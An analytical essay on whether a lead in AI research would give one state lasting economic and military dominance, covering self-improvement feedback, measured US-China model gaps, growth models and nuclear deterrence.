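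A sharp threshold is also an extreme assumption. Followers use AI in their research too. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim their own models already speed up their work. If AI made the leader's research twice as fast and a follower's 1.8 times as fast, the gap would grow by only 2.4 months of progress in a year.

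However fast an AI does research, a laboratory still has to train and test each generation before that generation can work on the next. If each generation takes three months, A gets through two before B crosses the threshold, and if each takes two weeks, A gets through thirteen. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capabilities could not shoot up towards infinity within a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approached zero. Even if it did not, they could still grow faster than exponentially.

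### What AI companies report

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports these figures from an index that Anthropic published in September. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without people.

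Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including messages between staff, so the 26 per cent is self-reported. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. That access would make such claims easier to check.

If the quarter of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 35 per cent faster. This estimate leaves out AI's help with other tasks, and Anthropic reports that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of its research. But work that AI finishes quickly may have to wait for people. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

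Other company figures are also better evidence of heavy AI use than of faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report OpenAI's claim that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. More code does not necessarily mean better AI, and a company may spend heavily on a tool before it knows how much the tool helps.

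Most estimates of actual productivity come from asking staff. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold increase from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider survey reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models could not yet automate much research. A review by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By then, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests to measure how well they could work alone.

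Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This finding is again self-reported, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests, gives it some outside support. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, even though AI took on much more of the research in that time. A speed-up that began very recently might not be visible yet.

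### How strong the feedback has to be

Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but they tend to find the easiest ones first, so each new improvement takes more work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these two effects using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large, the total levels off at five times the original gain. If each further gain is instead 1.2 times as large as the one before, the tenth is about six times the original, and the gains keep growing.

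Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate has three steps:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the resources devoted to research have also roughly tripled. So 15 per cent more research effort should eventually make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient.
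2. Making algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by one point.
3. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

One comparison of how close AI is to the threshold uses Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

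They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. An average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain were only twofold, it would be 9 per cent per point over those same eight points. Whether the feedback is strong enough therefore depends on how much AI helps and when that help arrived, and nobody has good measurements of either.

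Two of the authors describe the estimate as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up.

A lead could grow even if the feedback stayed below this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume a fixed supply of researchers and chips in their test, but a leading state would keep adding both. A single jump in research speed would also widen the gap, as in the example of A and B, even if it led to no further jumps.

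The acceleration might also be narrow. AI may become very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing software and proving theorems, while improving more slowly at messier work. A could then be years ahead in some fields and only months ahead in others.

### How followers catch up

A follower does not have to rediscover everything the leader discovered. When a laboratory publishes a method, its rivals can use it without paying for the failed experiments behind it. They can also run and build on open models, whose weights (internal numerical settings) anyone can download. Open models help American developers as well as Chinese ones. The Decoder notes that Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on a Chinese open model.

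A follower can also learn from a closed model through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it examples of good work that would be expensive to produce another way, without access to the stronger model's weights. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling leading American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

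A follower cannot start distilling a stronger model until it can use that model. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake. The leader can also make distillation harder by limiting who may use its model or by blocking accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but so far this has helped the United States more than China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Some of those who returned to China are important, including the chief executive of Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers. But Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for testing new ideas.

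Theft could close the gap fastest, because a spy who copied a model's weights would get the finished model without the delay of distillation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. This is why Aschenbrenner, who favours racing, wants American companies to improve their security.

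### The measured gaps

Epoch AI uses its index to compare American models with Chinese ones, and open models with closed ones. Two government bodies have made their own comparisons. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Chinese open models on cyber tasks. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields.

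Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports the figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
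| UK AI Security Institute | Closed models and Chinese open models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Best American and Chinese models, published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6% |

The best current estimate is that China is six to seven months behind the United States. Ahmed (2026) reported this estimate, by Epoch, in November 2026 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap at three to six months. Ahmed also reported that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightened its chip controls and American companies defended themselves against distillation.

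The size of the lead matters politically because, as Amodei argues in an essay that Qian quotes, American laboratories can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Sources agree less about the trend. The UK institute found that Chinese open models had caught up after trailing by six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found that the gap was widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record.

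### Why the measurements disagree

Some of these measurements cover different things. The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, because American companies release open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. A comparison of cyber skills may not apply to mathematics, where CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with the best American models.

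The choice of field explains only part of the difference between estimates. The UK institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that were four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall, even though CAISI found cybersecurity to be one of the model's weaker fields. The choice of test questions can also affect the results. DeepSeek presented its model as roughly equal to the American models of early 2026, but the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested.

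AI models also improve in jumps, so a gap in months depends on when someone measures it. In July 2025, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba slightly outscored the Google model that had taken the top spot on Epoch's index four months earlier, which put China about four months behind. Leading Chinese models released in September, November and December scored about the same as Alibaba's, so by the end of the year the gap had grown to about nine months.

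*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes several ways to deal with these jumps. An analyst can match the follower's model with the next better American one, which understates the delay, or with the next worse one, which overstates it. Instead, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

The same problem affects Epoch's comparison of open and closed models. The average gap was four months, or 8 points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the best closed models have recently made a large jump. The gap has changed little since October 2025, when an earlier Epoch analysis found a three-month lag (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

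We cannot convert a percentage gap between scores into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising. If the best score rises by 20 per cent a year, a 3 per cent gap equals about two months, but if it rises by 5 per cent a year, the same gap equals about seven. The gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. If one model gets 97 per cent of the answers right and another gets 94, the scores are about 3 per cent apart, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

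### Changes at the top

The United States has held the top position on Epoch's index since 2023, but no single American company has held it throughout. OpenAI was first in September 2024. Google overtook it in March 2025, OpenAI regained the position about two weeks later, and Google took it back in November. That makes at least three changes in fourteen months, counted from Epoch's tables. In each case the two models' margins of error overlap, so some of these changes may not have been real.

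Chinese companies can lose ground just as quickly. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

A country with several companies near the top can stay ahead when one of them falls behind, so a national lead is more durable than a company's. Having several such companies also means that the leading company's closest rival is often in the same country. If research suddenly became ten times as fast at one American company, other American companies might be only weeks from doing the same, and China months away.

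### What public tests leave out

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its models immediately. If the Chinese company matches the American model seven months after its release, the real gap is eleven months. If Chinese companies held their models back for longer than American ones, the comparisons would overstate the gap. Unreleased models matter especially for feedback, since a laboratory can use them for research long before releasing them.

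A model's score also does not measure how many copies of it a country's chips can run. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this does not make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

### Copying a leader that speeds up

China has stayed within about half a year of the United States on average, but this may not continue if AI research accelerates. If A's research becomes ten times as fast, a seven-month lag will equal seventy months of progress at the old pace. To keep the capability gap as small as it is now, B would have to match each of A's advances in about three weeks.

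A could also stop releasing its best models. B can distil a model only if B can query it, so B would learn little from a model that A used only for its own research. Companies have a reason to keep selling access, because the income pays for more chips. But a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might think secrecy was worth the lost income.

B could still catch up through theft. If it stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could cross the threshold immediately, closing a gap of five years in a day. B would then have the same AI but perhaps fewer chips to run it on. It might also gain less from A's methods than A does, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in algorithms have mostly helped models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A might therefore pull ahead again, this time because it had more chips.

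## Whether a lead in AI would bring economic dominance

A state needs time to turn a lead in AI into a much larger share of the world economy, however it keeps that lead. Suppose state A produces 25 per cent of world output, roughly the American share today, and advanced AI raises its growth to 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent. After about nine and a half years, A's economy would be twelve times its original size and A would produce 75 per cent of world output.

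If the other countries start growing at 30 per cent too, A's share stops rising:

| Time before the others match A's growth | A's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| Seven months | 28% |
| One year | 30% |
| Three years | 40% |
| Five years | 52% |
| Nine and a half years | 75% |

Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best American and Chinese models at seven months. If the rest of the world turned AI into growth seven months after the United States did, the American share would rise by less than three percentage points. In this example, being first brings little advantage unless the other economies keep growing slowly for years. Faster growth would shorten the time A needs. If its economy doubled every year, a one-year head start would raise its share to 39 per cent, and it would reach 75 per cent in a little over three years.

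### How a larger economy could pull away

In the example, A's share stays fixed once everyone grows at the same rate. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that A's share might keep rising. An economy today cannot quickly produce more workers. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output. A larger economy could then grow faster because it was larger.

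In Davidson's simplest version, a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Suppose A starts out twice as large as B, and at first A grows at 10 per cent a year and B at 5. A is three times as large as B after five years and eleven times as large after nine. The formula makes A's output infinite after ten years, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit sets in. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

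Trade among other countries would make it harder for the leader to outgrow them. If every other country traded freely, they would grow as one economy with 75 per cent of world output, and the United States would fall behind. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

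No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would suffer at first. If the United States did so, for instance, it would have to reinvent the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, or might threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

He finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. In his own example, an American AI may be brilliant at designing robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad, so a superintelligent AI might end up directing German workers in German factories. The first robots would then be in Germany, where they could build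 more robots.

To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, including sales to other democracies. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually coordinated government. It might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls into a general effort to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong expects leaks and spying to decline sharply once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. That seems plausible for research inside a data centre, but a foreign buyer could still take apart a robot to learn how it works.

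Davidson's other route to dominance is through space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could keep its economic lead even after others had copied all its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. Even if it could not, an already dominant country could make its position permanent this way.

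### Sytsma's model

Sytsma's model tests whether a lead of 3 to 24 months can grow into lasting dominance without any conquest. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, in how widely they use AI (deployment) and in the hardware they have to run it. Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

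- Change in the quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × deployment gap
- Change in the deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The two λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improving the AI increases its use. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow when β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z.

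Suppose copying alone would close each gap at 20 per cent a year, so both λ terms are −0.2. If the two gaps are equal, they shrink at 10 per cent a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow at 10 per cent a year when both are 0.3, even though the follower copies just as fast.

A shortage of hardware can protect the leader, even though it limits how widely the leader can use its AI. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that and earn more still. If this loop is strong enough, a poorer follower cannot afford the hardware to keep up.

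If λₓ is positive, the leader's AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and in the model it always widens the gaps.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The most extreme outcome is a leader whose income per person is a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year, close to the 27 points in the example of state A.

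| Length of head start | Gaps eventually close | Hundredfold gap, if investment responds quickly | Hundredfold gap, if it responds slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but barely affects how often the gaps close, which depends on the feedback. In the runs where the gaps grew without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Sytsma's definition counts this as a decisive economic advantage because the gap is still growing, but few people would call a lead of that size dominance.

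The table's headline figures depend mostly on how often the simulation assumes an intelligence explosion, so the 50 per cent figure for a hundredfold gap should not be read as its probability. Sytsma draws λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it is positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive λₓ means an explosion, and the gaps then cannot close. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other runs, only about one in eighteen did, and the gaps closed in more than half.

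The upper limit of 0.5 is a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The model also keeps λₓ constant for 20 years, while Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then.

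The follower's chances of stopping the leader depend on the same feedback. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower can respond once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest response combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into more hardware. This combination prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of the cases with one. The first figure comes from just 82 runs. It is also hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income per person could impose such controls, unless it supplied something the leader could not replace.

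Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and AI accidents, and it represents trade only through the general rate of copying. It also assumes that AI can do any job a person can. This assumption matters most for the main historical argument against the economic premise.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their economies, whether or not they invented them. Many industries can use these technologies, but each has to reorganise its work around them, so they take decades to raise productivity. During that time other countries can learn about the invention, and the country that uses it most widely gains the most.

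Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise, he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many industries than to the country's lead in cotton textiles, which many historians emphasize. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

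He thinks the winner in each case had more people with the right ordinary skills. Britain had mechanics who could build and repair machines. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and, later, computer scientists and programmers. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but too few people with these skills may invent a technology and still gain less from it than its rivals.

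If AI follows this pattern, having the best model is a poor predictor of which countries will benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from AI just because they lead in developing it. A country's labour market, public finances and readiness for social change matter as much. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers already emphasise efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world more than a race to AGI. This is partly because China has fewer advanced chips.

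Three cases is a small sample, and all three technologies were tools that people had to learn to use. A RAND report on the economics of AI contrasts a "Tool World", in which AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", in which AI can do the work itself and make copies of itself. In an Agent World, a company short of engineers could run more copies of an AI engineer. The skills Ding emphasizes would then be much less scarce, and a lead in AI might turn into growth within years instead of decades.

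Economists have mostly studied the effects of AI that can do some human tasks but not all of them. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the president's 2026 economic report, cites the view that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but analyzes only narrower AI.

If AI can do the work without skilled staff, as the reply to Ding holds, this also helps the follower, because a country that steals or copies the AI does not need skilled staff either. And AI workers would still need permits, customers and machines. Even Sytsma, who assumes that AI can replace any worker, bases the pace of adoption partly on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of users.

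### Energy, factories and minerals

A new technology can favour countries that already have the resources it needs. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of railways, which favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. Advanced AI would similarly favour countries with plenty of electricity, factories and minerals.

The United States is not clearly ahead in the physical economy, since China generates about twice as much electricity. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, by the American think tank FAI, warns that the United States has spent forty years specialising in knowledge work while its industry declined. That could be a disadvantage if AI makes knowledge work cheap, because physical production would then be the scarce and valuable part of the economy.

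Suppose half the work in an economy is physical, and AI makes the other half instant but doesn't speed up the physical work. Output can then at most double. If this happened only in state A, which starts with 25 per cent of world output, its share would rise to 40 per cent and stay there until robots could also do the physical work.

Construction also takes time. Sytsma cites evidence that a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to complete, and a data centre between 15 months and five and a half years. A state with a seven-month lead could not finish either before its rival caught up, unless AI made construction much faster. Davidson estimates that once AGI exists, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year. That would be very fast by historical standards, but a rival one year behind would still have time to respond.

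Rivals can also withhold supplies the leader needs. CFR's *U.S. Economic Security* recommends larger American stockpiles of critical minerals and more domestic production of the chemicals and circuit boards that go into chips, because other countries, especially China, could exploit American dependence on foreign supplies in a conflict. A follower that controls such supplies might be able to cut them off before the leader finds other suppliers.

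### Other ways to gain or lose power

The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is near or already exists and considers how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be none.

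The study proposes five mechanisms through which either country could gain or lose power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the information people see around the world;
- new military capabilities;
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Control over information could give a state influence without making it much richer, for example if people in other countries relied on its AI for news and advice. Losing control of the AI itself could wipe out the benefits of being first. A state that replaced workers quickly might grow faster but become less stable. CNAS recommends programmes to protect society from this shock.

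The study also casts doubt on whether China is in the same race. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. It recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the country that comes second would have enough time to recover.

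### What the second state gets

A follower can buy the AI services it cannot copy. In Davidson's German example, the follower's gain depends on how much the leader's companies compete. A single American company selling superintelligent labour could charge enough to keep most of the profit. If several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit instead.

In the growth example, if the others reach A's 30 per cent annual growth one year later, their economies would be about eleven times their original size after ten years. A's would be about fourteen times its original size, so a one-year delay would leave the others with about four-fifths of A's growth. Without advanced AI, their economies would have grown by only a third.

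In RAND's one-shot game, with the first prize at 100 and the earlier illustrative values for the danger and the advantage of accelerating, states face a prisoner's dilemma only if the second prize is below 50. On these figures, a one-year delay makes the second prize 79, so the game is an assurance game. A five-year delay makes it 31, so each state is tempted to accelerate even if the other holds back. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a delay of about three years, or about 21 months if each state counts half of its rival's income as a loss to itself.

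These thresholds depend on the growth rates and the level of danger, and they assume that the leader lets the follower catch up. But if a government expects to match its rival's growth within a year or so, income alone gives it little reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

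## Whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance

A state that expects to share in AI's economic growth within a year or so may still race because it fears what a stronger rival could do in the meantime. The third premise of the winner-take-all belief is that the leader could use its AI, or the wealth from it, to dominate every rival militarily. Rivals with nuclear weapons are the hardest to dominate, and both China and the United States have them.

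### Why a weaker state can refuse

A state has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. That capability depends on how many of its weapons would survive, so states hide them in submarines, bury them in hardened silos or keep them moving. The United States spreads its weapons across submarines, silos and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say the threat of retaliation was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

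In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon discusses the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The relative size of armies and economies therefore matters much less than it used to. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, and would be almost helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it has kept developing them despite American superiority.

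Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but have little power to coerce it on matters it cares about. If so, becoming ten times as rich through AI would not by itself let a state dictate to a nuclear rival.

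Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each state would lose 1,000 units of value in such a war, and state A demands a concession worth 5 to A and 10 to state B. A should accept a risk of at most 0.5 per cent to get the concession, while B should accept up to 1 per cent to avoid making it, so B can outbid A even if A has a far larger army. If A instead demands that B's government step down, that government might value its own survival at 500 and accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

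Suppose AI lets A destroy or intercept most of B's weapons, so that A would lose only 100 in a war. A would then accept a 5 per cent risk of war for the small concession and would win that dispute. But if removing B's government is worth 20 to A, A would accept a risk of only 20 per cent, and B would still hold out. To win that contest, A would have to cut its own war losses to less than 40. A partial advantage could therefore give A bargaining power without dominance.

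### Three ways around retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disrupt the communications the rival's leaders would use to order retaliation. Or it could shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that with superintelligence, better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is why he thinks a lead of a couple of years would be decisive.

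Parts of this are plausible. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at problems like finding a missile truck in a mass of images. AI could also combine faint clues from many sensors to track submarines. The American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough for a splendid first strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could revive the idea of a first strike that starts and ends a great-power war within hours.

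In his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) uses the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that might suddenly give a significant advantage to the first state that has it. He based the testimony on a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

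Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at breaking through cyber defences that its owner could completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. The enemy might still have its nuclear weapons, so this AI would not necessarily bring dominance over a nuclear power.

The second of Mitre's five problems also counts against the idea that the first state to develop AGI wins. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. AGI could change whether forces are easier to hide or to find, and whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. A state that reorganised its forces around these changes could gain more than the state that invented AGI.

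### How reliable it would have to be

A splendid first strike has to destroy almost everything at almost the same time. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one could be enough to make victory meaningless. Suppose state B has 100 separate weapons, and state A has the same independent chance of destroying each of them:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
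|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

A can combine several good methods instead of relying on one that is nearly perfect. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 per cent of B's weapons, disrupted communications stop B from using 90 per cent of the rest, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of those launched. Each weapon then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, and if B started with about 100 weapons, A escapes unharmed about nine times out of ten. This makes the military premise more believable, because AI would only have to be very good at several tasks.

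But the failures might not be independent. If B has found a way to deceive the AI that A uses to track B's missile trucks, A might miss all of them. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has overlooked something like this, its chance of success cannot be above 90 per cent, however good its figures for individual weapons are. At 90 per cent, A should attack only if dominance is worth more than a ninth of what it would lose if the attack failed.

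A could not remove this doubt with a realistic test, because it could not rehearse an attack on every submarine B has, and a trial attack on B's command networks might look like the start of a war. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk American cities by acting on it.

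B would also try to make A's task harder, and would not need equally advanced AI to do so. It could build decoys, cover roads with netting or drive its trucks faster. In missile defence, decoys are often much cheaper to build than the interceptors needed to stop them. The United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing.

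Destroying B's leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response if the country is destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Governments that feared AI-enabled attacks on their communications might rely more on such arrangements, which would protect deterrence but make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground.

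Strategists disagree about whether A would have to avoid all retaliation. Most academic theorists say that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that stopping the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long rested on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it is worth being able to limit the damage. The auction example partly supports both views, because limiting the damage helps A win smaller disputes but does not make B surrender its independence.

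### How soon the leader could act

The leader also has to act before its rival adapts. In Winter-Levy's account, the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. If it does, a state's nuclear forces will at times be vulnerable.

These periods are most likely to result from better software. B might not notice if A suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals it was already collecting, whereas covering the ocean with sensors or building a national missile defence would take years and be visible to B. Better software would therefore be the fastest way to find B's weapons and the hardest for B to detect, though finding them would be only part of the task.

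Fearon points out that even after someone produces a brilliant design for a weapon, people still have to build factories, organise production and settle thousands of small questions on which they disagree, and then the armed forces have to learn how to use the weapon. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind even an overnight breakthrough, but says nobody can know by how much.

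Suppose AI cut the time the leader needed to build a national missile defence from ten years to two. A rival seven months behind, as China has been on average, would have AI as capable as the leader's was at the start of the project, with 17 months left before the system was ready. The leader's AI would have improved by then too, but the rival would only need to defeat the system, which is usually easier than building it.

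That calculation is much less reassuring if A's AI research accelerates sharply, because the same seven months would cover years of progress. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about nuclear deterrence, and thinks governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely.

A might also lose its lead before it could use it, if B attacked A's AI project or stole its results. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* on the threat from espionage, but this is not independent support, because two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote that paper.

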